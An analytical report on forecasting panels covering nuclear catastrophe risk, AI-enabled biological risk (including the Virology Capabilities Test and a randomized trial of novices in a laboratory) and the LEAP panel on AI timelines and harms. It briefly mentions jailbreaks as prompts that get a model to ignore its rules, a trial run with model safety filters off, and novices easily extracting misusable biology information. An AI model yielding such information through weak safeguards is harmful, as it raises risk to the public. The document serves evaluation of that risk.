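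Close calls are also easy to misuse. One participant assumed about one close call a year, supposed that one in roughly twenty years would lead to a catastrophe, and put the risk by 2045 at 5%. But one catastrophe in twenty years is a risk of about 5% a year, which compounds to 66% by 2045.

### Which conflicts and events matter most

The researchers asked participants to suppose that a catastrophe had happened by 2045 and to divide 100% among its possible causes: five pairs of adversaries and an "other" category. Russia and NATO received the largest average share, but the shares were fairly even. The table gives median shares from experts who chose to answer detailed questions about a pair and from those who didn't. Participants could not choose the fifth pair, Israel and Iran, for detailed questions.

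| Adversaries | Experts who chose this pair | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% |
| Korean Peninsula | 28% | 20% |
| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% |
| China and the USA | 15% | 10% |

These are shares of the total risk, so for an expert whose overall forecast is 5%, a 20% share means a 1% chance that the pair causes a catastrophe by 2045. Only the difference on Korea was statistically significant, and just 15 experts chose that pair. Those experts may know about dangers that others miss, or they may have chosen to study Korea because it already worried them.

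Participants also forecast whether certain events would happen by 2030, and how each would change their forecast of catastrophe. In the next table, a multiplier of 2 means that the event would double the forecast probability of catastrophe. "War" means more than 500 deaths in one year from fighting between the two countries.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
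|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Nuclear launch after a false alarm | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| War between Russia and the USA | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| War between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |

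About 15% of participants said an accidental explosion would lower their forecast, because it might frighten governments into taking more care.

Which events are most important to watch depends on their probability as well as their multipliers. Multiplying the two gives the share of the total risk that comes from futures in which the event happens. For the experts, this share is 58% for an invasion of Taiwan but only 4% for a deliberate attack, despite the attack's larger multiplier. If there is no invasion by 2030, an expert with these median views should lower a 5% forecast to about 2.8%. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions, and only 36 experts gave a multiplier for Taiwan.

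The medians also don't fit together well. A catastrophe before 2030 would have to begin with one of the three kinds of nuclear explosion in the table. Multiplying the experts' chance of each by their forecast of catastrophe if it happens, then adding the results, gives at most

$$1\% \times 20\% + 1.3\% \times 15\% + 1\% \times 5\% \approx 0.45\%$$

That would put over 90% of the 5% risk they forecast in the years 2030 to 2045. The experts may have expected the danger to rise sharply, but they probably didn't check that their answers were consistent.

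Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts for every kind of war, but not for the spread of nuclear weapons. They gave a 5% chance that a country other than Iran would acquire its first nuclear weapon by 2030, compared with the experts' 1%. Proliferation is the topic on which Tetlock and colleagues found specialists more accurate than generalists.

### How participants judged policies

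In the second survey, participants considered six general policies and some for particular adversaries. They forecast the risk of catastrophe if governments adopted a policy, and the researchers divided this by each participant's overall forecast:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{catastrophe if adopted})}{P(\text{catastrophe})}$$

A relative risk of 0.75 means a 25% reduction from the overall forecast. That forecast already includes some chance that governments will adopt the policy, so the figure slightly understates the difference between adopting and rejecting it. If adoption has a 15% chance, a 25% reduction from the overall forecast is a reduction of about 28% from the risk if governments reject the policy.

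| Policy | Reduction: experts | Reduction: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews, in which each state looks for ways it could launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Shared risk rules for AI in nuclear command, and a halt to high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
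| All nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| The US president needs others' approval to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty against making new material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

The researchers asked separately about the combined effect of all six policies instead of calculating it. If each policy removed its share of whatever risk the others left, the medians would combine to give a 65% reduction for the experts and 36% for the superforecasters. The experts' answer of 50% suggests they expected the policies to overlap. The superforecasters' answer of 42% is slightly higher than their calculated figure.

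Both groups preferred the crisis network and failsafe reviews. When they ranked policies for a hypothetical $500 million grant, 70% of experts and 77% of superforecasters put the network in their top three. Supporters thought it could prevent misunderstandings, and many cited the Cuban Missile Crisis. Skeptics replied that some states ignore the hotlines they already have.

The groups agreed on priorities but disagreed about how much the grant would reduce risk. Experts thought it would raise the network's chance of adoption from 15% to 25%, while superforecasters thought it would raise that chance from 10% to 18%. Multiplying each increase by the expected reduction in risk and by the group's forecast of catastrophe gives 0.125 percentage points of risk removed for the experts and 0.012 for the superforecasters, a tenfold difference. Williams and colleagues caution against using their results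 to estimate cost-effectiveness, partly because the survey doesn't cover how far deaths in a war might exceed 10 million.

### Do the forecasts show what policies would cause?

Like other conditional forecasts, the multipliers for events don't measure cause and effect. For example, a treaty between Russia and the United States might lower someone's forecast only because it is a sign of better relations. For policies, the researchers told participants to count only the effects of the policy itself.

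This makes the question causal, but the answers are still opinions that events can barely test. Suppose states build the crisis network and no catastrophe follows. Someone who put the risk at 5% and thought the network useless would have given that outcome a 95% chance. Someone who also started at 5% but expected the network to cut the risk by a quarter would have given it 96.25%, so the outcome would hardly favor either of them.

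The researchers' data cleaning also favored the policies. For the five general policies other than limiting the president's authority, they treated an answer that the policy would increase risk as a mistake unless the participant had explained it. They didn't require an explanation from people who said a policy would reduce risk. In the final data, nobody said any of those five policies would increase risk, while 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters said limiting the president's authority would. The researchers also acknowledge that their list leaned toward limiting nuclear forces, although some experts believe stronger arsenals would make war less likely.

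### After New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 after its only permitted extension. Participants had answered in 2024, while the treaty was still in force. The 25 experts who considered a successor treaty gave it a 20% chance of adoption and thought it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20%.

These figures imply that learning there will be no successor should raise a 5% forecast only to about 5.25%, because the experts already thought that outcome 80% likely. The real increase could be larger if failed talks were also a sign of worsening relations.

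A later article on the same survey, described in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same medians of 5% and 1%, so it doesn't show how views have changed since 2024. In a narrower project, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus asked professional forecasters about escalation between the United States and China. Most questions covered a period of about five years, including one on whether either country would put neural networks into its nuclear command systems before 2028.

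The first test of the FRI panel will be five questions that resolve in 2026, including ones about the number of nuclear warheads in the world and the number of deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine during 2025.

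## Two panels on AI and human-caused epidemics

FRI has run two panels on whether AI makes it easier to cause an epidemic. The first underestimated AI and the second overestimated it. Most members of the first panel thought language models would not match a top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. Members of the second panel expected language models to more than double novices' success in a biology laboratory, but novices with the models completed the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

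### What the first panel predicted

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 generalists for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The generalists had strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

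The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a consortium of engineering biologists, biosecurity researchers at think tanks, and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most had a doctorate, and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Williams warned against treating the XPT's few biology experts as representative, partly because FRI had recruited some of them for their work on existential risk. The 2025 sample is larger and closer to laboratory work, although people who attend AI and biosecurity workshops may worry about the subject more than other biologists do.

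The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 things that language models might be able to do by the first quarter of 2026, and asked how each would change the forecast. Several of these, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test, each raised the experts' median to about 1.5%. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 0.3% would mean a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and a constant annual risk of 1.5% would mean a 14% chance.

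*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the generalists gave similar answers but provides no separate figures for them. This is surprising because in the XPT, the biology experts' median for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was almost four times the superforecasters'. The 2025 question was about a much smaller disaster only a few years away, which may be why the two groups disagreed less. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate estimate that both experts and forecasters reviewed, also estimates that the annual risk would rise several-fold with better AI.

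Individual forecasters may have disagreed even though the two medians agreed. FRI's chart of the experts' forecasts shows a 95% confidence interval around each median, which indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not the range of their answers. When FRI put almost the same question to its second panel, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

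The median expert's two figures also imply something about how likely she thought the virology result was. Let *E* be the epidemic, *C* a model matching the virologists by early 2026, and *q* the probability of *C*. Then

$$P(E) = q\,P(E\mid C) + (1-q)\,P(E\mid \text{not } C)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so *q* can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. An expert who thought the result was more likely than that should already have given a higher overall forecast.

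### The virology test

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well people or AI models can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Each question comes with several statements, and a correct answer must select every true one and no false ones. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 16 chance of answering correctly when there are four statements, and a 1 in 1,024 chance when there are ten. Human experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but could not ask colleagues or language models.

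Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%, and it outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from each one's own field. FRI had asked about a higher standard than the average virologist, so it worked with SecureBio to compare o3 with teams of virologists. The model matched the best-performing team.

Most experts had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median participant across both groups expected the virology result after 2030, but the question resolved within months, so that forecast was wrong by at least five years. FRI thinks models had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

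Some of this error came from misjudging what AI models could already do. The test's developers believe that public models had overtaken human experts many months before anyone could measure it. A biologist who had last tried a chatbot a year earlier might have given a forecast that was sensible for that chatbot but outdated for newer ones. Forecasters usually rely on checking the current state of things before predicting how fast it will change, but nobody on the panel could have looked up how the models compared with experts.

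### How much safeguards would help

FRI also asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. At 50%, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. She lowered it to 0.4% if governments and companies took two kinds of precaution:

- AI companies would have to keep their most capable models on their own servers, where users can't strip out the safeguards, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.
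- Major economies would require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to check their customers and the sequences they ask for.

In this scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk to the 0.3% baseline, and the precautions remove 0.85 points, about nine-tenths of the increase.

The experts' median forecast was lower if half of all non-experts could make influenza (1.25%) than if a model scored well on the difficult virology test (1.5%), although the first would be much more alarming. The experts may have thought that a model as good as the best virologists would mainly help trained people, who could do more damage than novices. They may also have answered each question without comparing their answers.

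The forecast for safeguards also depends on how well they work, and those on public models in 2025 were weak. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices access to several models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. The experts' 0.4% forecast is for a world with better safeguards than the novices encountered.

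### A trial with 153 novices

A language model that can answer a virologist's questions might still be of little use to a novice in the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested this in a randomized trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

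The novices had up to 156 hours over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and the only training was in safety and a four-hour introduction to language models. The main question, registered in advance, was how many would complete all three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

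The table combines the success rates for single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the main result.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

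The percentages in the last row represent five and four people. Two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead, so the result is weak evidence on whether the models slightly helped or slightly hurt. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to succeed. Because so few people finished, the trial lost much of its power to detect a difference. If language models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

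Other parts of the data show signs of a modest benefit. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with language models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimate that language models made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered test.

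The language-model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so a good start on one task can put a group ahead at several steps.

### Who predicted the trial best

After Active Site contacted FRI in August 2025, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report these median forecasts for the share of novices completing all three core tasks. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

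| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The superforecasters expected about six of the 76 people in the internet group to succeed, and five did. They expected 16% of the language-model group to succeed, or about 12 of 77 novices, but only four did. If each novice had had a 16% chance, four or fewer would have succeeded only about 0.4% of the time. So the trial was large enough to show that even the most cautious group of forecasters expected too many novices to succeed with AI.

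It is less clear that the forecasters overestimated how much AI helps relative to the internet. Their overall medians imply that language models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which is within the trial's confidence interval. Part of their mistake was overestimating how easy the tasks were, with or without AI.

This is especially true of the virologists, who had the largest errors in both columns but the smallest implied ratio, 1.3, which is close to the trial's pooled estimates. Dividing one median by another is a crude way to infer what a group believed, but it suggests that the virologists had a fairly reasonable idea of what AI would add and a poor idea of what novices can do. People who have practiced a technique for years may forget how hard it was to learn. Active Site's own planners made the same kind of mistake after consulting experts and running a pilot, though they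 underestimated novices at cell culture.

The evidence that superforecasters beat experts is weak. Parry and colleagues compared each group of forecasters with the rest and found no statistically significant differences. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the language-model group (p = 0.065). The p-values for superforecasters against all the experts were 0.24 for the language-model group and 0.73 for the internet group. The second is surprisingly high, given medians of 8% and 20%. The test compares averages, so a few superforecasters probably gave high answers that raised their group's average toward the experts'.

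The researchers also drew many new random samples from the real forecasts and recalculated the medians for each. The three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. Parry and colleagues call the order robust, but 75% is well below the usual 95% standard.

The list of the most accurate individuals is somewhat better evidence, at least about the virologists. FRI scored everyone's quantile forecasts on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 people were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of no virologist being among the top 15 of 77 would be about 1.5%. But all 12 questions were about one experiment, so a forecaster who expected novices to struggle would have done well on most of them, even if their reasons were bad.

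The superforecasters' lead could also come from a general tendency to expect little change. In the XPT, that tendency made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. It would have helped them here too, because it improves accuracy whenever a technology progresses less than expected, even if the forecaster knows little about it.

### Why the panels erred in opposite directions

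The two panels predicted different things. The virology test measures what a model knows when someone gives it a well-written question. The trial measured what hands-on work a person with no experience could do after asking a model for help. Even if the model has the knowledge, the novice can fail by asking the wrong question, missing an error in the answer, or carrying out the instructions incorrectly.

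Zhang and colleagues' results can usefully be compared with Active Site's because their novices used much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The novices worked on eight sets of written and computer-based biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed this comparison.

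The range for the written tasks starts at 2.63, just above the 2.62 where the range for the laboratory tasks ends. The exact figures should carry little weight, because test accuracy and success at a laboratory task are different measures and only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests in Zhang and colleagues' study. But the models were similar for both kinds of task, so their age can't explain why AI helped so much more with the written ones.

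People lose some of the benefit of a model even on written tests. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which means novices sometimes abandoned a correct answer or never got the model to produce it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

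The models also made mistakes that a novice could not catch, often suggesting the wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. People with language models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description.

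Between the second and eighth weeks, the people who had language models came to think them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Like the people without models, the forecasters had to imagine how much the models would help, without watching anyone try to use them. By the time the forecasters answered, o3 had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and anyone who took this as a guide to laboratory work would have expected a large effect.

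The error may also have a cause unrelated to AI. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters, on average, overestimated how well treatments in social science experiments would work. Researchers tend to test treatments that people expect to succeed, and forecasters hear mainly about the reasons a treatment might work. If this explains much of the error, the same panel would also have been too optimistic about other aids, such as a new textbook or better pipettes.

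### What the result did to forecasts of an epidemic

FRI also asked the 77 forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. The outbreak could result from an accident, such as a laboratory leak, or an attack. The damage clause makes this event slightly broader than the one the first panel considered.

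The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median of 0.18%, but the two sets of forecasts overlapped almost completely. The middle half of the 15 forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. As in the XPT, people's accuracy on the questions that resolved was a poor guide to how likely they thought a disaster was.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast of all 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the median of the 15 most accurate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

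The trial may not account for the whole change, because the forecasters also saw one another's predictions before answering the second time. This probably helps explain why their answers ended up closer together. Parry and colleagues correctly describe the narrower range as greater consensus, but people who are unsure move toward a group's median whether or not it is right.

Many forecasters had good reason not to change their forecasts. Someone who thinks that most of the risk comes from accidents in professional laboratories, or from governments with trained staff, learns little from an experiment with undergraduates. The trial also left out other obstacles. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and the virus that participants made is easier to produce than influenza and cannot replicate on its own. One of the trial's researchers writes in a post published by METR (2026), a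 research organization that tests AI systems, that the experiment covers one type of threat, and that a study of whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder to run.

FRI asked how the forecasters would respond to a future trial with newer models. If 25% of the language-model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median forecast of the risk of an outbreak would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The fivefold laboratory advantage in the first scenario would slightly more than double the forecast risk, which makes sense if skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

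The second panel's baseline of 0.3% also raises a question about the first panel's conditional forecasts. In early 2025, the first panel's median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the best virologists on the test, and a model did so within months. If the experts had meant this literally, the median in a later survey should have been well above 0.3%. But the median of the second panel's 77 forecasters was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's before the news.

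The comparison is not exact, because the 1.5% came from experts alone, while 30 of the 77 were superforecasters. Some of the 77 may not have known about the virology result. People may also have changed their minds about the test once a model passed it. When matching the best virologists seemed at least five years away, they probably imagined that an AI able to do it would have many other abilities. The system that passed was a chatbot already in use, and no epidemic had followed. People can reasonably decide that a milestone matters less than they had thought, but if they do so whenever a milestone arrives, conditional forecasts are a poor guide to how worried they will be later.

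### Evidence since the trial

The trial used language models available in the summer of 2025, which are now well out of date. Companies released four new frontier models during its eight weeks alone, according to METR. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September 2026 review, still cites the trial when it calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. No one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

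An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had access to an AI model with staff who had only the internet. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. The pilot involved about ten people, too few for firm conclusions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported larger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the institute's finding that models make non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus. This fits with the fourfold advantage on written tasks, since writing a protocol mostly takes knowledge. The institute also says that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they have a language model. Comparing this with Active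 Site's result would require knowing how many novices succeed at the same tasks without a model, and Active Site's trial showed that even specialists estimate this badly.

METR's post argues for a new trial about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known written test of biology research skills. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. Finding people who can run a trial is harder, since the first took a team of four more than a year. It is also unclear whether such trials overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker, who might spend months learning to use a model well.

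After seeing the 2025 figures, the forecasters gave a median success rate of 7% for novices with language models in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 one. The middle half of their answers for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range is very narrow for people who had just missed by a factor of five, and it implies that a year of progress in AI will make almost no difference in the laboratory. With 77 people in the language-model group, 7% would be five successes. Superforecasters had expected twelve the first time, and a result that high or higher would suggest that the forecasters had overcorrected.

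## The recurring panel on AI progress since 2025

In June 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI roughly once a month. FRI plans to continue the panel for at least three years. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100 and, if it did, expected this by 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047. Early results suggest that AI is improving faster than most of the panel expected.

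### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the panel and its first three surveys, which FRI calls waves. The 339 experts belong to four groups:

| Group | Experts | Where FRI found most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | Highly cited AI researchers and authors of top-rated conference papers |
| Industry | 76 | Contributors to leading AI models, and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million |
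| Economics | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a panel of leading US economists, and conferences on AI |
| Policy | 119 | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI |

The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, mostly people who had put a lot of effort into earlier studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Not everyone answers every survey. According to FRI's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second survey.

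FRI had advertised for XPT volunteers and picked those with the most expertise. For LEAP, it listed people whom policymakers might consult about AI and invited them. About 280 (7%) of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists completed at least one survey. Others joined because an invitee had recommended them.

Because FRI recruited from a list, it could compare the people who joined with those it had invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of invitees.

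Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. They gave some people's answers more weight and others' less, until the panel resembled the invited group in age, gender, education, experience, region, lab employment and ties to effective altruism. The reweighting hardly changed the median forecasts. But it can correct only for traits the researchers measured. For example, an expert who thinks AI is overhyped may be less willing to spend an hour a month forecasting it, whatever their age or employer.

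LEAP panelists answer alone, without teams or discussion, partly because debate had rarely resolved disagreements in the XPT. They also have to answer nearly every question, which makes their scores easier to compare.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000. FRI adds prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. That comes to about $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters. Differences between the two groups' forecasts could therefore partly reflect differences in effort.

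### Uncertainty and disagreement

For many questions, panelists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Murphy and colleagues use these to separate two reasons why the panel's forecasts are spread out: each person is unsure, and people disagree with one another. They fit a curve to each person's three answers to estimate a full probability distribution, then pool everyone's distributions. If person *i*'s distribution has mean *μᵢ* and variance *σᵢ²*, the variance of the pooled distribution is

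$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{average}(\sigma_i^2) + \operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)$$

The first term measures individual uncertainty and the second measures disagreement. Suppose one expert expects an outcome of 10% and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The first term is 25 and the second is 100, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the total.

Across LEAP's questions, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounts for 51%. One question was what share of US work hours people would spend using generative AI in 2030. The median expert said 18%, up from about 4% in late 2024. The pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 points, and individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance. If the experts had all agreed but been no more certain, the standard deviation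 would have fallen only to about 16 points.

Among the public, uncertainty accounted for 37% of the variation. Members of the public were more confident than experts, relative to how much they disagreed with one another.

These percentages depend on the curves the researchers chose. Half of each panelist's probability lies below the 25% quantile or above the 75% quantile, where the panelist gave no answers, and the extremes of a distribution strongly affect its variance.

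### How the groups compare

Murphy and colleagues compared experts and superforecasters on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on 69% of these forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. If you picked one person from each group at random, the expert would expect faster progress about 55% of the time.

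Experts and superforecasters differed widely on some questions. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about medicine, expecting drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

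A lack of statistical significance doesn't prove that two groups agree, especially when one has only 60 people. The same caution applies to the four kinds of expert, who differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons. Murphy and colleagues consider this close to what chance would produce. Chance would produce about 20, but the comparisons overlap, so the excess may mean little. There is no sign of a large divide between skeptical economists and optimistic AI company employees.

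FRI used the public sample to check whether better forecasters expect faster AI progress. It had accuracy scores for 832 members of the public from 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away. The more accurate half expected significantly slower progress than the other half on 28% of forecasts and significantly faster progress on 22%, with no significant difference on the rest. As in the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions was only weakly related to people's views of AI.

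### A misreported scenario question

In the first wave, FRI described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The moderate scenario lies between these.

FRI asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. Their average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. FRI first reported these as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, explained why this was wrong, and FRI revised its report.

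Suppose one forecaster is certain that 23% of panelists in 2030 will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but only the second thinks there is a 23% chance that most panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

A commenter on titotal's post also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. Panelists who expect AI to stall have to choose it anyway, and its description might raise other panelists' expectations.

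### When the panel expects AGI

In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked whether more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, AGI here means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
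- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the experts' forecasts.

The 2050 date for AGI doesn't account for the 20% chance that the panel won't recognize AGI this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

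The definition is also strict. An AI that outperformed almost every lawyer, programmer and accountant would not qualify if good professionals still beat it in one other office job. Some leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but they may be using looser definitions. The result also depends on what panelists think at the time, and people may expect more of AGI as AI improves.

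### How views changed in nine months

Wave 8 also repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 from the first wave, in summer 2025. Panelists rated the impact on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 includes agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level. The table shows the average expected levels for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

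| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and closed about half the gap with the experts. The outcome they most often chose as most likely went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

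Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one, and 11% lowered it by more than one. They may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same news, but many people probably also find it hard to use such an abstract scale consistently. The repeated question was about impact, so the answers don't show whether anyone's expected date for AGI changed.

### Forecasts of harm and catastrophe

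Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. The overall chance by then is therefore about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

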